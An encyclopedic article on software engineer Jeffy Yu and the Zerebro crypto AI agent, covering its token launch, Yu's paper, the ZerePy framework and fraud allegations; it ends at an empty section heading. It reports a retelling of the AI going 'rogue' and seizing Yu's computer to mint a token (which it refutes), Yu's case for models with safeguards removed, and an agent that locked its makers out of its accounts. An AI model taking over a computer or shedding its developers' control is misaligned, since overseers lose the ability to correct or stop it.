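# Jeffy Yu: software engineer and creator of the Zerebro AI agent

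## Yu's work before Zerebro and the crypto AI-agent scene of 2024

Jeffy Yu is a software engineer and the creator of Zerebro, an AI agent that appeared in October 2024. Zerebro posted on social media, released music and images, and had its own cryptocurrency. Yu, who used the name @jyu_eth on X, ran the project with a co-founder known as Tint. ZerePy, code that other developers could use to build agents, and projects under the name Blorm followed. Most of this happened within about a year, after cryptocurrency traders suddenly became interested in chatbots with social media accounts. Yu's earlier work is much less well documented.

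### Tokens, wallets and agents

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers accept new entries only under shared rules, so no single company can quietly rewrite an old one. Zerebro's token began on the Solana blockchain, and the project also used Ethereum, Polygon and Base.

A token is a tradable unit on such a ledger, and a wallet is an account controlled by whoever holds its secret key. Each wallet's address and transactions are public, so anyone can see which wallet created a token and when, to the second. The ledger does not record who held the key or whether a person or a program initiated the transaction, so the blockchain alone cannot show how much an AI agent did by itself.

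Most tokens are interchangeable, like coins, but a non-fungible token (NFT) is unique and usually represents a single work, such as a digital picture. Creating an NFT is called "minting".

A memecoin is a token whose price depends mainly on attention and jokes rather than earnings or use. Dogecoin is the best-known older example. The website pump.fun made memecoins very easy to create. A user enters a name, a ticker symbol and a few other details, pays a small fee, and the token exists on Solana. The first units sell along a "bonding curve", a formula that raises the price as people buy, so the earliest buyers pay far less than later ones. A token that attracts enough buyers moves to an ordinary crypto exchange.

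Press reports usually measure a memecoin's success by its market capitalization, which is the latest price times the number of tokens. This reflects excitement about the coin reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of money made. If a billion tokens exist and the last one sold for 30 cents, the market capitalization is $300 million, even though buyers may have paid far less in total. The holders could not all cash out at that price either, because it would drop as soon as many of them sold.

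A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. ChatGPT is the most familiar product built on one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen texts to change how it writes or behaves. A developer who wants a bot with a strange voice can fine-tune a general model on strange writing, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch.

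A model on its own only produces text. In an AI agent, the model chooses actions, such as publishing a post or sending a transaction, and ordinary software carries them out. An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or approving each step. A developer may let the software publish whatever the model writes, or may read the drafts and pick the good ones, and a follower on X would see the same kind of feed either way.

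### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Before 2024, an Australian digital artist who goes by Rhett Mankind had already made a memecoin called Turbo with help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *This artist just made a memecoin that skyrocketed to a $77 million market cap* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023) presented him as an artist using a clever tool, and he was clearly in charge of the project.

The events of 2024 started with Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand who had no interest in tokens. According to Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!*, he likes to tinker with language models and see what he can build. One of his projects was the Infinite Backrooms, a website of recorded conversations between AI models. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* describes a "recursive loop" in which two instances of a model talk to each other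 without end, mostly about the meaning of existence. Each reply becomes the other instance's next prompt, so the conversation can drift far from anything a person would have asked for.

That experiment led to Truth Terminal, a bot with an account on X, which Ayrey released in spring 2024. It posted crude jokes and pseudo-religious musings, and often returned to the "Goatse Gospel", an invented religion named after a notorious shock image from the early web. According to BeInCrypto, few people noticed the bot until July, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began talking with it and gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The bot then expressed interest in launching a token, and an anonymous developer made one.

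That token was Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), which appeared on pump.fun in October 2024, and Truth Terminal's account endorsed it. About a week later, Blockworks reported that GOAT's market capitalization was just under $300 million and that the bot's public wallet held more than $500,000 in assets. Ayrey said he was "not a crypto person at all" and seemed surprised by what traders had made of his experiment.

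Ayrey built the bot, Andreessen gave it money and publicity, and an anonymous developer created the token. The model's role was to write posts, though it is uncertain how independently it did so. BeInCrypto states that the bot ran its account without human involvement, while Blockworks describes its choice to endorse GOAT only as "apparently independent". Blockworks's wording is safer because outsiders could see the posts but not how they were produced.

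Fartcoin, another memecoin of that autumn, involved the same division of labour. Fortune (2024), citing the crypto news site Decrypt, reported that a chatbot came up with the idea and an unidentified person carried it out on pump.fun. By mid-December Fartcoin had a market capitalization of $1 billion, which Dogecoin had taken eight years to reach. An AI's role in a token's origin story was evidently enough for traders, even if the AI could not carry out tasks itself.

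The introduction to blocmates' *Zerebro Founder EXCLUSIVE* (2024), a podcast interview with Yu from December 7, describes Zerebro as one of many new agents on Solana and Base that quickly followed Truth Terminal and GOAT. Zerebro's token dates from October 25, the same month as GOAT, and by the time of the interview it was among the largest tokens that had started on pump.fun.

Yu's paper *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, dated October 29, 2024, cites the Infinite Backrooms in its introduction and lists scraped conversations from the site among the texts used to fine-tune Zerebro. The paper also treats GOAT as proof that stories written by an AI can have "tangible economic impacts". That claim is true but incomplete, because the argument leaves out Andreessen's money and the anonymous developer. Yu claimed a large advance over GOAT, reporting in the paper that Zerebro had created its token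 itself.

### From blockchain intern to co-founder

Nearly everything on record about Yu's earlier career comes from a few sentences in a long report by Alea Research, a crypto research platform, that makes the case for buying Zerebro's token. The report is undated, but it places ZerePy's public release in the previous week. Yu announced that release on December 21, 2024, so the report must be from about the end of that month.

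According to Alea Research, Yu and Tint met in 2021 at an "on-chain educational startup", where Yu was a blockchain engineering intern. Alea doesn't name the company or describe its product, but "on-chain" means that a product keeps some of its records or payments on a blockchain. In education, these could be course certificates or rewards issued as tokens. Interns in such jobs often work on smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain, or on software that connects a website to its users' wallets. It is unknown whether Yu did either, though both would have been useful preparation for building an agent that would mint NFTs and hold tokens.

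The startup closed in 2022 and the two went separate ways. Tint gained experience at the blockchain projects Tron, Cosmos and Polygon. *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a proposed class action that a buyer of the token filed in a New York federal court, broadly matches this account of Tint's career. The complaint accuses both founders of fraud, and its contents are allegations rather than findings. It identifies Tint as Agustín Cortes and says he publicly emphasised his earlier work in business development and partnerships at major crypto organisations. This gives the account some support, though both sources may rely on what Tint said about himself.

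Yu turned to AI when "ChatGPT-3" was released, according to Alea Research. No product had that name, and the reference is presumably to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Alea says only that Yu became immersed in AI during the slightly less than two years between that release and Zerebro, and it names no employer, product or code. This is the largest gap in the record, because it covers the whole period in which Yu would have learned to build something like Zerebro.

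The gap does not make the story implausible. The design in Yu's paper relies heavily on existing parts, including OpenAI's models and a commercial database, which Yu combined and connected to social media and a blockchain. A capable developer who already knew how wallets and tokens worked could have learned to do that in two years or much less.

According to Alea, the launch of the Truth Terminal bot inspired Tint, who saw a market forming and got back in touch with Yu to combine what each had learned. Alea does not say which month this was. If Tint contacted Yu soon after the bot's release in spring, the pair had about half a year to work on Zerebro before its token went on sale. If he did so only after the GOAT boom began, they had less than four weeks. The timing would suggest whether Zerebro was an engineering project that happened to coincide with a craze or a quick response to it.

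Their roles fitted their backgrounds. According to *Beckwith v. Yu*, Yu presented themselves as the technical architect, and Cortes handled the token's economics, distribution and partnerships. Bankless called the pair Zerebro's creators in the episode notes to *Zerebro's Crazy Rise & The Future of AI Agent Artists* (2025), a podcast with both of them, but a month earlier blocmates had introduced Yu as "the founder".

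Alea Research states that it never had a commercial relationship with Zerebro and that nobody paid for the report, but it discloses that members of its team, including those who worked on the analysis, may have held the tokens they wrote about. Token holders gain if the founders look experienced, and the report leans that way. Alea credits Zerebro's success to years of persistence and lessons from failure, though the facts it gives for Yu are one internship and one closed startup. The biography probably came from Yu and Tint themselves, since the report's references are largely the project's own website and paper, interviews with the founders and links to their profiles. Still, an internship at a company that failed is an unlikely thing to invent, and nothing in the other documents contradicts it.

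Claims about Yu's education and about better-known employers have weaker support. The plaintiff in *Beckwith v. Yu* alleges that Yu emphasised academic training in computer science and professional experience in AI-related roles. In a footnote, the plaintiff adds that the founders' LinkedIn profiles listed experience at Google and Stanford credentials, without specifying whose profile listed which. The plaintiff argues that buyers would have believed such claims, but the complaint does not establish whether they were true. The description of Yu as a "Stanford tech prodigy" is not reliable evidence because it comes from a false 2025 obituary. Without confirmation from a university or employer, these claims do not belong in an account of Yu's career.

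Yu's interviews might cover the rest of this history, but their published outlines focus mostly on Zerebro and its token. The topics blocmates lists include Yu's plans for Zerebro and the future of AI memecoins, but not Yu's earlier jobs. In Bankless's outline, the segment on how Zerebro came to be takes up about two and a half minutes of a 72-minute episode.

Yu's affiliation on the paper is Parallel Polis, and the contact address uses a web domain of that name ending in ".llc", the American abbreviation for a limited liability company. That suggests a small firm, perhaps Yu's own, although the domain name doesn't prove that a company was registered. The paper contains no information about what Parallel Polis did, who else worked there or whether it existed before Zerebro.

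The affiliation line is weak evidence in any case. It lists a second author, "GPT-o1", affiliated with OpenAI, which means only that Yu wrote the paper with the help of an OpenAI model. Ayrey had similarly listed "C. Opus", evidently Anthropic's Claude Opus, as his co-author on a 2024 paper that Yu cites.

A better-known organisation is also called Parallel Polis. Crypto News Navigator's *Parallel Polis* describes it as a non-profit in Prague, founded in 2014, that promotes privacy, cryptocurrency and decentralized technology. Its interests are similar enough to Yu's to cause confusion, but no evidence connects Yu to it. Neither Alea Research nor the complaint mentions Parallel Polis, so the paper is the only evidence linking Yu to any organisation of that name.

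## How Zerebro was built and how far it acted on its own

Most of what is public about Zerebro's design comes from the paper that Yu wrote with GPT-o1 and published four days after the token went on sale. Outsiders could check little of it. According to the complaint in *Beckwith v. Yu*, only the founders had access to the model, its training process and the project's internal tools. A few of the paper's claims can be compared with blockchain records and other companies' documentation, and some do not match.

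### From a message to a post

Zerebro was a set of programs built around a language model. Yu gives GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, as an example of the kind it used. Pieces of code called "action handlers" each did one job, such as posting on Twitter, generating an image or minting artwork on the Polygon blockchain. Another component kept a log of messages.

When someone replied to one of Zerebro's posts, the software sent the reply to text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can find related texts even when they share no words. The software then searched Pinecone, a commercial database designed for such lists, where it had stored Zerebro's earlier conversations. In the code Yu printed, a search returns the five closest matches by default.

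The language model received the new message together with those older conversations. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up stored texts related to the current conversation and gives them to the model before it generates a reply. A language model doesn't otherwise have access to past conversations, so retrieval would have let Zerebro refer to something a follower had written a week earlier.

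Yu divides the model's work into "high-level" and "low-level" reasoning without defining either. Presumably the model first picked an action and then wrote the words. A further step rated the draft's sentiment, which Yu presents as a check that the draft met platform rules and ethical standards. That seems a weak check, since a post of any tone can be harmless or break a rule. An action handler then published the post, and the software stored the exchange in Pinecone for later searches.

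Once started, this loop could run without a person. In October 2024 it was less complete than later descriptions suggest. Yu listed a single memory covering Telegram, X and the social network Warpcast as a planned improvement. About two months later, Alea Research described Zerebro's memory as unified.

The paper's short program for the memory contains a mistake. It creates a Pinecone index, which stores the embeddings, for lists of 768 numbers. But text-embedding-ada-002 produces lists of 1,536, according to OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022), and the sample code in Pinecone's *text-embedding-ada-002* also uses 1,536. Pinecone rejects embeddings that don't match the index's size, as sjai (2023) reported in *Vector dimension does not match the dimension of the index* after trying to store the same kind of embedding in an index made for eight numbers. Anyone who ran Yu's program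 from scratch would get the same error when first trying to save a conversation.

Zerebro could still have had a memory. The program creates an index only if none with the chosen name exists, so it could have worked with one that Yu had already set up correctly. More likely, the code is an illustration that nobody ran, perhaps drafted by GPT-o1. Either way, it is poor evidence of how the working system was built.

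### Fine-tuning and hyperstition

Zerebro's voice came from fine-tuning. Yu reports training the model on "schizophrenic responses" and the Infinite Backrooms conversations. Yu wanted a model that jumped between unrelated ideas, and expected its unpredictable posts to spread more easily.

Blockworks' *Zerebro*, a sponsored article whose claims the site did not verify, also lists Truth Terminal conversations, Gen Z slang, posts from Reddit, 4chan and Twitter, and material from crypto influencers as training material. Neither account gives the number of texts or explains where the "schizophrenic responses" came from. They could have been rambling internet posts or transcripts of people with a diagnosis, and the difference matters for privacy and consent. Yu cites a study to link schizophrenia with creativity, but its title refers to schizotypal personality, a set of personality traits that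 is not the same as the illness.

Yu also argues that models with their safeguards removed have legitimate creative uses, and that identity checks should control who gets access to them.

The paper's central idea is hyperstition, a term Yu takes from the philosopher Nick Land and uses for a fiction that becomes real because it spreads and people act on it. For example, if enough people believe that a worthless memecoin will become valuable, they buy it and the price rises. Yu argues that an AI agent could move markets by producing such fictions, and presents Zerebro's own token as an example.

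The idea describes memecoin prices reasonably well, but it also creates a problem for the paper. A story about an agent that launched its own token gives people a reason to buy, which can raise the price whether or not the story is accurate. The token's success is therefore no evidence that the agent launched it on pump.fun without human help.

### The paper's four experiments

Yu reports four successful experiments, in which Zerebro held long conversations with itself, posted on social media, made art, and minted and sold that art as NFTs. Yu describes each result in a few sentences, with no measurements or comparison against another system. Yu says the social media posts achieved "high engagement rates" but gives no count of likes or replies, and calls the art "aesthetically pleasing" without saying who judged it.

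The art sales should have been the easiest result to document, since NFT transactions are public, but Yu writes only that Zerebro sold "numerous" works and gives no number, price or transaction. The paper is dated October 29, but Alea Research writes that Zerebro moved into NFTs "from November". There may have been earlier sales that Alea didn't count, or Yu may have revised the paper after October 29.

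The most ambitious technical claim is that Zerebro's design prevented model collapse. This fault can appear when developers train each new model on text written by the previous one, and rare things disappear along the way. Suppose an unusual expression occurs once in every 10,000 sentences of a model's output, and the next model learns from only 1,000 sentences of that output. There is about a 90% chance that those 1,000 sentences won't include the expression.

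According to Yu, Zerebro avoided model collapse because people kept adding varied messages to its memory. But retrieving those messages changed only what the model read before it answered and did not train the model. To test for collapse, Yu would have had to train a series of models on one another's output and check what was lost. Yu mentions mixing human and AI text in training, but describes no such series.

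The self-conversation experiment is an especially odd fit because its new material came from the model instead of from people. Zerebro talked to itself, and the software saved those conversations to its memory. This could have been a good test of a different question, whether an agent that keeps rereading its own writing becomes repetitive. Yu would have needed to measure repetition and compare the results with a run in which the memory was switched off. Yu names diversity and coherence as things to evaluate but gives no figures for them.

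The paper also ends with a disclaimer that its sources were still "undergoing active revision for accuracy, completeness, and proper attribution". A catalogued abstract of the work by Yu labels it a draft. The paper is useful as a statement of what Yu was trying to build, but it doesn't establish that the system worked as described.

### The token launch of October 25, 2024

Yu's boldest claim about the agent concerns the launch, which required a good deal of preparation by people. According to Yu, Zerebro received prompts, a program called the Self-Operating Computer, and a wallet with a small amount of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, to cover transaction fees. The program's developer, OthersideAI, describes it as a framework that lets multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, operate a computer.

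The instructions for OthersideAI's *Self-Operating Computer* require a person to install it, start it and enter a key for OpenAI's models. On a Mac, the user must also grant the "Screen Recording" and "Accessibility" permissions. These let the software capture the screen and control the mouse and keyboard, so a model can choose where to click and what to type.

Yu says Zerebro used its retrieval system to look up how Solana and pump.fun worked, then filled in the token's details on pump.fun's website and submitted the transaction itself. He says it then promoted the token on Twitter, Warpcast and Telegram.

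A model that could read a screen might well have completed pump.fun's short form. But Yu also writes that the agent specified the total supply and the "distribution mechanisms", which pump.fun doesn't let users choose. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) describes a fixed procedure in which the site creates one billion tokens, puts 793.1 million up for sale on the bonding curve and reserves the rest for trading on an exchange. Zerebro's token had the standard supply of one billion.

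According to transaction records cited in *Beckwith v. Yu*, a wallet created the token at 05:55:11 UTC and, in the same transaction, bought 153,285,714 tokens, about 15% of the supply, before anyone else could buy any. The paper leaves out this purchase.

The cost of this purchase can be calculated from Pump.fun's bonding curve, a pricing formula that keeps the product of the SOL and token reserves constant. The reserves include 30 SOL that nobody paid in, which sets the starting price. The figures in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* imply a starting reserve of 1,073 million tokens. Removing 153,285,714 tokens raises the SOL reserve from 30 to 35, so the buyer paid 5 SOL before fees. That was less than $1,000 at the time, and the stake would have been worth millions of dollars within weeks.

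The result is exactly 5 SOL, which suggests a deliberate order for a round sum. An agent could have entered the amount, but somebody had to put the money in the wallet first. The SOL was also used to buy tokens, whereas Yu mentions SOL only for transaction fees.

According to the complaint, pump.fun lists one wallet as the token's creator, but a different wallet made the transaction. The listed wallet bought about 1.06 million tokens 86 seconds after the launch. The plaintiff alleges that Yu and their co-founder, Cortes, controlled both wallets. Yu's paper describes only one, so its account of the launch is simplified at best.

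On October 28 the token moved from pump.fun to Raydium, an exchange on Solana where software sets prices from pooled funds. This was an unusual success. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) found that the share of pump.fun tokens making that move peaked at less than 2%. The text of Yu's paper gives the token's market capitalization as $13 million, while the catalogued abstract gives $3 million after the move to Raydium. Yu doesn't date either figure. Memecoin prices change quickly, so both could have been right at different moments, or one could be a typing error.

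The story became more dramatic in retellings. Bankless' *Zerebro* (2025) described an AI that went "rogue", seized control of Yu's computer and minted its own token. Yu's paper contradicts this, since the agent used a wallet and control software it had been given for the purpose. Alea Research wrote that the launch took place "without human intervention", but its description follows the paper too closely to add independent support.

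The paper includes no screen recording or full log, either of which would have helped to show how much the agent did. Yu also does not say how many attempts it took or whether a person approved the transaction. The blockchain record would look the same if Yu had filled in the form by hand.

### Who wrote the posts?

Some followers suspected that people were writing Zerebro's posts. According to Alea Research, they pointed out that the code was not public and that the account sounded too "natural", and too strange, for an AI. Alea called the suspicion unfounded but offered no evidence against it.

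The style of Zerebro's posts is weak evidence of whether a person wrote them. A model fine-tuned on slang and disordered writing could sound much less like a typical chatbot, and a person could imitate that voice. Doubts about AI agents were reasonable at the time. According to ClaimDepot's *AI16Z class action alleges founders faked AI agent, misled investors*, the news site Protos reported on October 30, 2024, five days after Zerebro's token launch, that humans were operating another crypto project's supposedly autonomous agent.

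Zerebro may also have been partly autonomous, with the model writing the posts and Yu choosing which ones to publish. In that case, much of the account's apparent wit would come from his choices. Yu says the system kept a message log, which might have shown how often this happened, if at all.

The complaint in *Beckwith v. Yu* alleges that no working autonomous agent ever existed, but also that the agent's visible activity needed "human configuration, scripting, and manual oversight". The second allegation is easier to believe, and it implies that at least some software was running. *ZerePy*, the framework Yu released in December 2024, modestly supports this, since its documentation describes it as built from a version of Zerebro's backend. It doesn't include Zerebro's fine-tuned model, so other people could not use it to check how the original posts were made.

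### Tasks, goals and money

People who called Zerebro autonomous could mean that it carried out tasks without supervision, chose its own goals, or controlled its own money. Evidence of one of these is not evidence of the others.

The most believable of these claims is that Zerebro carried out tasks unsupervised. Its posting loop used ordinary parts, and software can easily run such a loop on a schedule. The token launch would have been harder, mostly because the model had to navigate a web page. Zerebro probably posted some messages without anyone approving each one, but it is unclear how many, or whether it completed the launch alone.

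There is no good evidence that Zerebro chose its own goals. Yu writes that Zerebro "was empowered" to create tokens and was assigned a wallet for that purpose, which sounds like a developer setting a task. Yu never describes the agent coming up with the idea of a token itself. Even if the model picked the token's name and symbol, it would have done so as part of a task that a person had given it.

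*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) defines an agent as software that carries out tasks on its own in pursuit of a goal a human has given it. Zerebro could still easily meet that definition, though it wouldn't be the self-directed agent described in the Bankless story.

If Yu had a copy of the wallet's secret key, they could move the funds at any time, whatever the agent did. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains that a developer's promise not to interfere is not enough, because people can't prove that they have forgotten a password. The same applies to an agent's social media password.

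Nous Research and its collaborators tried to solve this by running an agent called TEE_HEE inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. The software generated its Ethereum wallet key there, changed the passwords of its email and X accounts, and removed the other ways of logging in. The chip then produced a signed certificate so outsiders could check which program was in control.

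Even that arrangement had limits. The developers could switch off the machine, and the system returned the account's credentials to them after seven days. TEE_HEE also relied on an outside company to run its language model honestly. Still, for those seven days there was a technical reason to believe that its makers weren't writing the posts or spending the money.

Yu describes no comparable protection for Zerebro. As far as the paper shows, a person set up the wallet, and nothing prevented that person from keeping the key. The complaint in *Beckwith v. Yu* alleges that the agent never independently controlled any wallet, and that from October 28 the founders moved large blocks of tokens out of the wallet that had created the token.

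Yu's plans for Zerebro also suggest human control. At the end of the paper, Yu says Zerebro would later gain the ability to trade on decentralized exchanges, supply funds to them and vote on how blockchain projects are run. By Yu's account, the agent had therefore created a token before it could do much with the proceeds.

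## ZerePy, Blorm and the other projects around Zerebro

Yu's team next split a version of Zerebro's backend into modules and turned it into ZerePy, a Python framework for other developers. ZerePy's code was public, unlike Zerebro's own.

Screenshots in *Beckwith v. Yu* show that Yu announced ZerePy on November 19, 2024, gave a progress update on December 10, and wrote "ZerePy has launched" on December 21, with a link to the code on GitHub. In *The Eliza Surge*, a mid-December newsletter, Bankless had expected the release within a week.

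### Setting up an agent

A developer downloaded the code, ran a program that accepted typed commands, and connected it to a language model and a social media account. The first version worked only with Twitter and models from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to early instructions preserved in *man is ai*, a renamed copy of the project.

The developer then wrote a personality file with a name, a short biography, some character traits and a few example posts. The sample file in *ZerePy* described an agent that was "Curious", "Creative", "Innovative" and "Funny", and didn't know how it had come to exist. Blorm, the group behind the framework, advised developers to invent a detailed backstory and choose very good example posts. These were the main way to give an agent a distinctive voice without fine-tuning.

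The same file listed the agent's tasks, each with a weight. In the sample, these were posting, replying and liking, all with a weight of 1. Once started, the software picked a task according to the weights, carried it out, waited and picked again, so each task would come up about a third of the time. Raising the weight of posting to 2 would make about half of the agent's actions posts. An optional setting multiplied the posting weight by 0.4 at night. With the sample weights, this would cut posting from one action in three to one in six and make the account's hours more like a person's.

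In this basic loop, the weights determined the agent's next action, and the language model only wrote the words. That is a very limited kind of agent, since the model normally chooses the actions. Max Huber, a developer who worked on the framework, describes a more capable design on a personal project page, *ZerePy*. Huber used LangGraph, a library for programs that call a model repeatedly, to let an agent turn a plain request into a series of actions and use the results of earlier steps.

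*ZerePy* gained blockchain functions after its launch. By January 13, 2025, its official instructions covered sending, swapping and staking tokens on Solana, and posting on the social network Farcaster. Support for Ethereum and several other services followed. One of the blockchain connections, a toolkit called GOAT that is unrelated to the memecoin, required the developer to enter a wallet's secret key. The software saved the key in a settings file, so the developer kept control of the money.

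### What ZerePy left out

Developers could use ZerePy to reproduce Zerebro's routine of reading and posting, but not its writing style, because ZerePy came without Zerebro's fine-tuned model. Blorm told those who wanted "creative outputs" to fine-tune their own model and pointed them to OpenAI's guide.

The first release also lacked memory. Alea Research's *Hyperstition*, the report that recommended Zerebro's token, lists memory and support for models running on the user's computer as planned additions. Support for local models arrived by mid-January, but later feature lists still didn't mention memory. Yu's paper had presented fine-tuning and memory as what made Zerebro special, so ZerePy contained the more ordinary parts of the system.

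There may have been a commercial reason to keep the model private. According to *Beckwith v. Yu*, the founders said they would sell access to their models through an API, which lets one program use another, priced in Zerebro's token. Free code could then have attracted customers for a paid model. The plaintiff alleges that the service never opened.

### Who built it, and what Blorm was

Huber claims credit for first organizing ZerePy's code into classes and for adding basic support for Twitter and the OpenAI and Anthropic models. That work made up most of the first release, so Huber deserves much of the credit for turning Zerebro's backend into something other people could use.

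Yu's share of the code is harder to establish. Yu announced ZerePy and reported on its progress, and as Zerebro's technical founder probably wrote much of the backend it came from. But the instructions credit only Blorm, and Huber's page describes only Huber's own work. Yu was not the sole author of ZerePy, and there is too little evidence to call them its main programmer.

Blorm was the name of the team and its GitHub organization, and also a brand. Huber describes working with "the Blorm team", and Yu's co-founder, Cortes, posted as "Tint Blorm". In the founders' private vocabulary, events happened by "Blormming" inside a "Blormverse". It is unclear whether Blorm was ever a registered company.

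Blorm was a small software organization. Its GitHub page lists five code repositories: ZerePy, two copies of it, a copy of the GOAT toolkit, and a dashboard whose name refers to ERC-721, Ethereum's standard for NFTs.

### How widely people used ZerePy

The official ZerePy repository has 577 stars and 252 forks on Blorm's page. A star is a GitHub user's bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither shows that someone got an agent running. For example, the instructions in the fork *man is ai* are the early ZerePy instructions under a different title.

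Better evidence of use comes from people who built on the code. Huber writes that several hackathons (short programming competitions) used ZerePy as a base. Allora, a network that supplies predictions from AI models, released a plugin for ZerePy agents. Huber and Allora both had an interest in making the project look successful, but a plugin requires a working framework.

The plaintiff in *Beckwith v. Yu* alleges that ZerePy was little more than placeholder files, with no installer or developer documentation. This is one of the complaint's weaker claims. By January 14, 2025, when Blorm archived a second copy of ZerePy, the code had 214 commits, or saved sets of changes, and instructions for installing and running it. Many of those commits could have been trivial, so the count is weak evidence of quality.

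Development of *ZerePy* lasted roughly seven months after its launch. In about May 2026, the tracking site SourcePulse listed the project with 586 stars and a latest commit that was ten months old, which puts the last change around July 2025. The site also showed no new issues or proposed changes in the preceding 30 days.

### The partnership with ai16z

ZerePy's best-known competitor was Eliza, an agent framework from the crypto collective ai16z. Eliza had passed 4,000 stars and 1,000 forks before ZerePy came out, according to Bankless, and ai16z's token had recently reached a market capitalization of $900 million.

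According to Alea Research, ai16z's team agreed to contribute to ZerePy, and Zerebro's team agreed to support Eliza. The arrangement made some sense because the frameworks suited different programmers. Eliza was written in TypeScript, which is common in web development, and ZerePy in Python, which most AI researchers use. But because the languages differed, neither team could simply copy the other's code, so cooperation would have taken a fair amount of work.

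It is unclear how much of that work happened. Bankless wrote in mid-December that ai16z was "now helping the effort", without describing a contribution. Blorm's repositories include no copy of Eliza, though its developers could have contributed from personal accounts. Either way, the announcement helped Yu's project by associating a newly launched framework with the most popular one in the field.

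Alea preferred Zerebro's approach to Eliza's, arguing that a small team in firm control would serve token holders better than a loose community of volunteers. It also sensibly warned that GitHub stars were a misleading guide to a token's price. But relying on a small team had a drawback, because once Blorm's developers stopped updating ZerePy, no wider community kept the official version going.

### Art sales and the Ethereum validator

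Alea names two Zerebro NFT collections, "zerebro (genesis)" on Polygon and "ZEREBRO" on Solana. The plaintiff in *Beckwith v. Yu*, who disputes nearly everything else about the project, also states that the founders sold Zerebro NFTs through the marketplace OpenSea.

Tint wrote in *Zerebro, the Agent that Bootstrapped Itself to Become an Ethereum Validator* (2024) that Zerebro earned more than 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, from art sales on Polygon in about a month. That was worth roughly $120,000 at the time. Tint did not list the sales or identify the buyers, some of whom may have owned the token and hoped to benefit from the publicity.

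Running an Ethereum validator requires a deposit of at least 32 ETH. A validator is software that checks transactions and sometimes proposes the next block of them for the ledger. The operator earns rewards for running it and can lose part of the deposit if it breaks the rules.

Yu announced the validator on December 12, 2024. In CryptoGlobe's *AI Agents in Ethereum Are Not Priced In* (2024), the investor Ryan Sean Adams of Bankless Ventures called Zerebro the first AI agent to stake 32 ETH and launch a validator. Tint was more careful and acknowledged a "limitation on the autonomy of an agent running a validator". Tint described the technical setup in the future tense and gave no validator number or address that readers could look up. A validator probably did start, but it is much less certain that Zerebro ran it.

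Running a validator doesn't require artificial intelligence, because the software follows fixed rules. It doesn't need the specialised chips used for AI either, which makes the project's partnership with io.net, a network that rents out such chips, a little strange. CryptoRank's *io.net Powers Zerebro’s New Ethereum Validator Service with Decentralized GPU Compute* reported that io.net would support the validator.

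The income was also small. Adams cited a yield of 3.2%, which on 32 ETH comes to about one ETH a year, or less than $4,000 at the time. Alea expected staking to help pay for operations and token buybacks. A single validator could have covered some server bills but could hardly have affected a token with a market capitalization above $300 million. Tint hoped to add validators on Solana, Sui and other blockchains, but those remained plans.

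### Music and Spotify

According to the sponsored Blockworks article, Zerebro's *Genesis* mixtape had more than 20,000 streams on Spotify. In mid-December, Bankless reported that Zerebro had just released another album, *THE MIAMI PACK*, and had 70,000 monthly listeners. Neither source explains how much of the composing, singing or editing the software did.

Under a plan called "listen to burn", the project would spend the income from this music on Zerebro tokens and then destroy them, making the remaining ones scarcer. By common estimates, Spotify pays 0.3 to 0.5 cents a stream, so 20,000 streams would have brought in $60 to $100. Purchases that small would not have moved the token's price, so any effect would have come from publicity about the plan.

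Spotify then apparently removed at least some of the music. The evidence is a question in Bankless' notes to its January 2025 interview with the founders, about how an AI could "get deplatformed by Spotify". The notes don't include a date, a reason or the name of a release, so it is unclear whether *Genesis* was affected or whether the music later returned.

The Opaium deal is even less clear. According to the Blockworks article, Zerebro signed to Opaium, a "music DAO", or a group that manages its affairs through tokens and online votes. The article does not explain what the contract covered or who ran Opaium, and it mentions no release from the deal. Alea also passed on rumours of a song with a well-known rapper, but did not name the rapper.

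### The bridge to Base

The bridge between Solana and Base was a more ordinary crypto product, and it seems to have worked. A bridge lets people use a token on a second blockchain, usually by locking or destroying units on the first and issuing the same number on the second to keep the total supply constant. Bankless reported that the project had adopted a bridging standard from the company LayerZero. According to Alea, holders could already move their tokens through a website called Stargate. The team had mostly connected the token to other companies' software, which was sensible.

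The Blockworks article also lists ZerebroSOL, a "liquid staking" token that the project launched with the company Sanctum. Such tokens let people earn rewards on deposited SOL while holding something they can still trade. The article gives no figures for ZerebroSOL's use.

### Zentients and the phone app

Yu announced Zentients, the most ambitious of the later projects, on December 29, 2024. It was to be a website where people could create agents without writing code, with pricing similar to pump.fun's. According to Yellow's *AI-Powered Altcoin Zerebro Rises 66% as Expansion Plans Unveiled*, users would pay a creation fee in Zerebro's token, and each new agent would get its own token on a bonding curve. Tokens that later moved to an exchange would trade against Zerebro's.

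This would have given people a reason to buy Zerebro's token even if they had no interest in Zerebro. It also depended on a steady supply of new agents whose tokens traders wanted, which required the memecoin craze to continue.

According to Coinlive, Yu's team acknowledged that ZerePy was still at an early stage and that the details of Zentients were not settled. Yellow reported that the token rose from $0.410 on December 30 to $0.684 and attributed the jump to the announcement. With a billion tokens in existence, the rise added about $274 million to the market capitalization before anyone could use the product.

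On January 11, 2025, Cortes posted a recap that listed work on Zentients' smart contracts and backend. The plaintiff in *Beckwith v. Yu* alleges that the site never got beyond promotional material. There is no sign that anyone launched an agent with it, so Zentients counts only as an announced project, though the team may have written code for it in private.

The phone app was also only a plan. Alea described it as an entertainment chatbot for Apple's devices, probably with a paid subscription. The team's ideas for clothing were even vaguer. The Blockworks article mentions print-on-demand items, made individually as orders arrive, whereas Alea emphasised limited editions for wealthy buyers.

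## Yu's public role, from the 2024 interviews to the 2026 lawsuit

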